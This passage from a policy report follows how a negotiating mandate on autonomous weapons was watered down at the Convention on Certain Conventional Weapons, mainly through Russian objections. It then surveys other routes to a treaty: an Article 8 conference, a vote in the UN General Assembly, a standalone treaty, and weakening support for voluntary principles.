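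The most detailed account of how the proposal shrank is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold wants a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but the wording can be followed from day to day:

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument" |
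| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

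The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In September, Austria had warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. The new mandate is somewhat stronger, since the group is supposed to produce a document, but Russia or the United States can still prevent that document from becoming law.

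### Routes outside the consensus rule

The parties still have one option within the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that Article 8 lets a majority of them call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By September, 70 of the 128 parties, more than half, had said they were ready for negotiations. But some might hesitate to force a conference on the major powers, and opponents would probably insist that the conference also decide by consensus.

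The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it can adopt a treaty without consensus. It did this in 2013, when it approved the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* reports that the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. That resolution only asked for states' views, so the vote overstates the support for a treaty on these weapons.

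Willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. They could restore the language on predictability and reliability and ban weapons that attack people. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it could stop its members from buying or hosting weapons that failed its tests.

Support for voluntary agreements has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the agreement meant to put such principles into practice, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.
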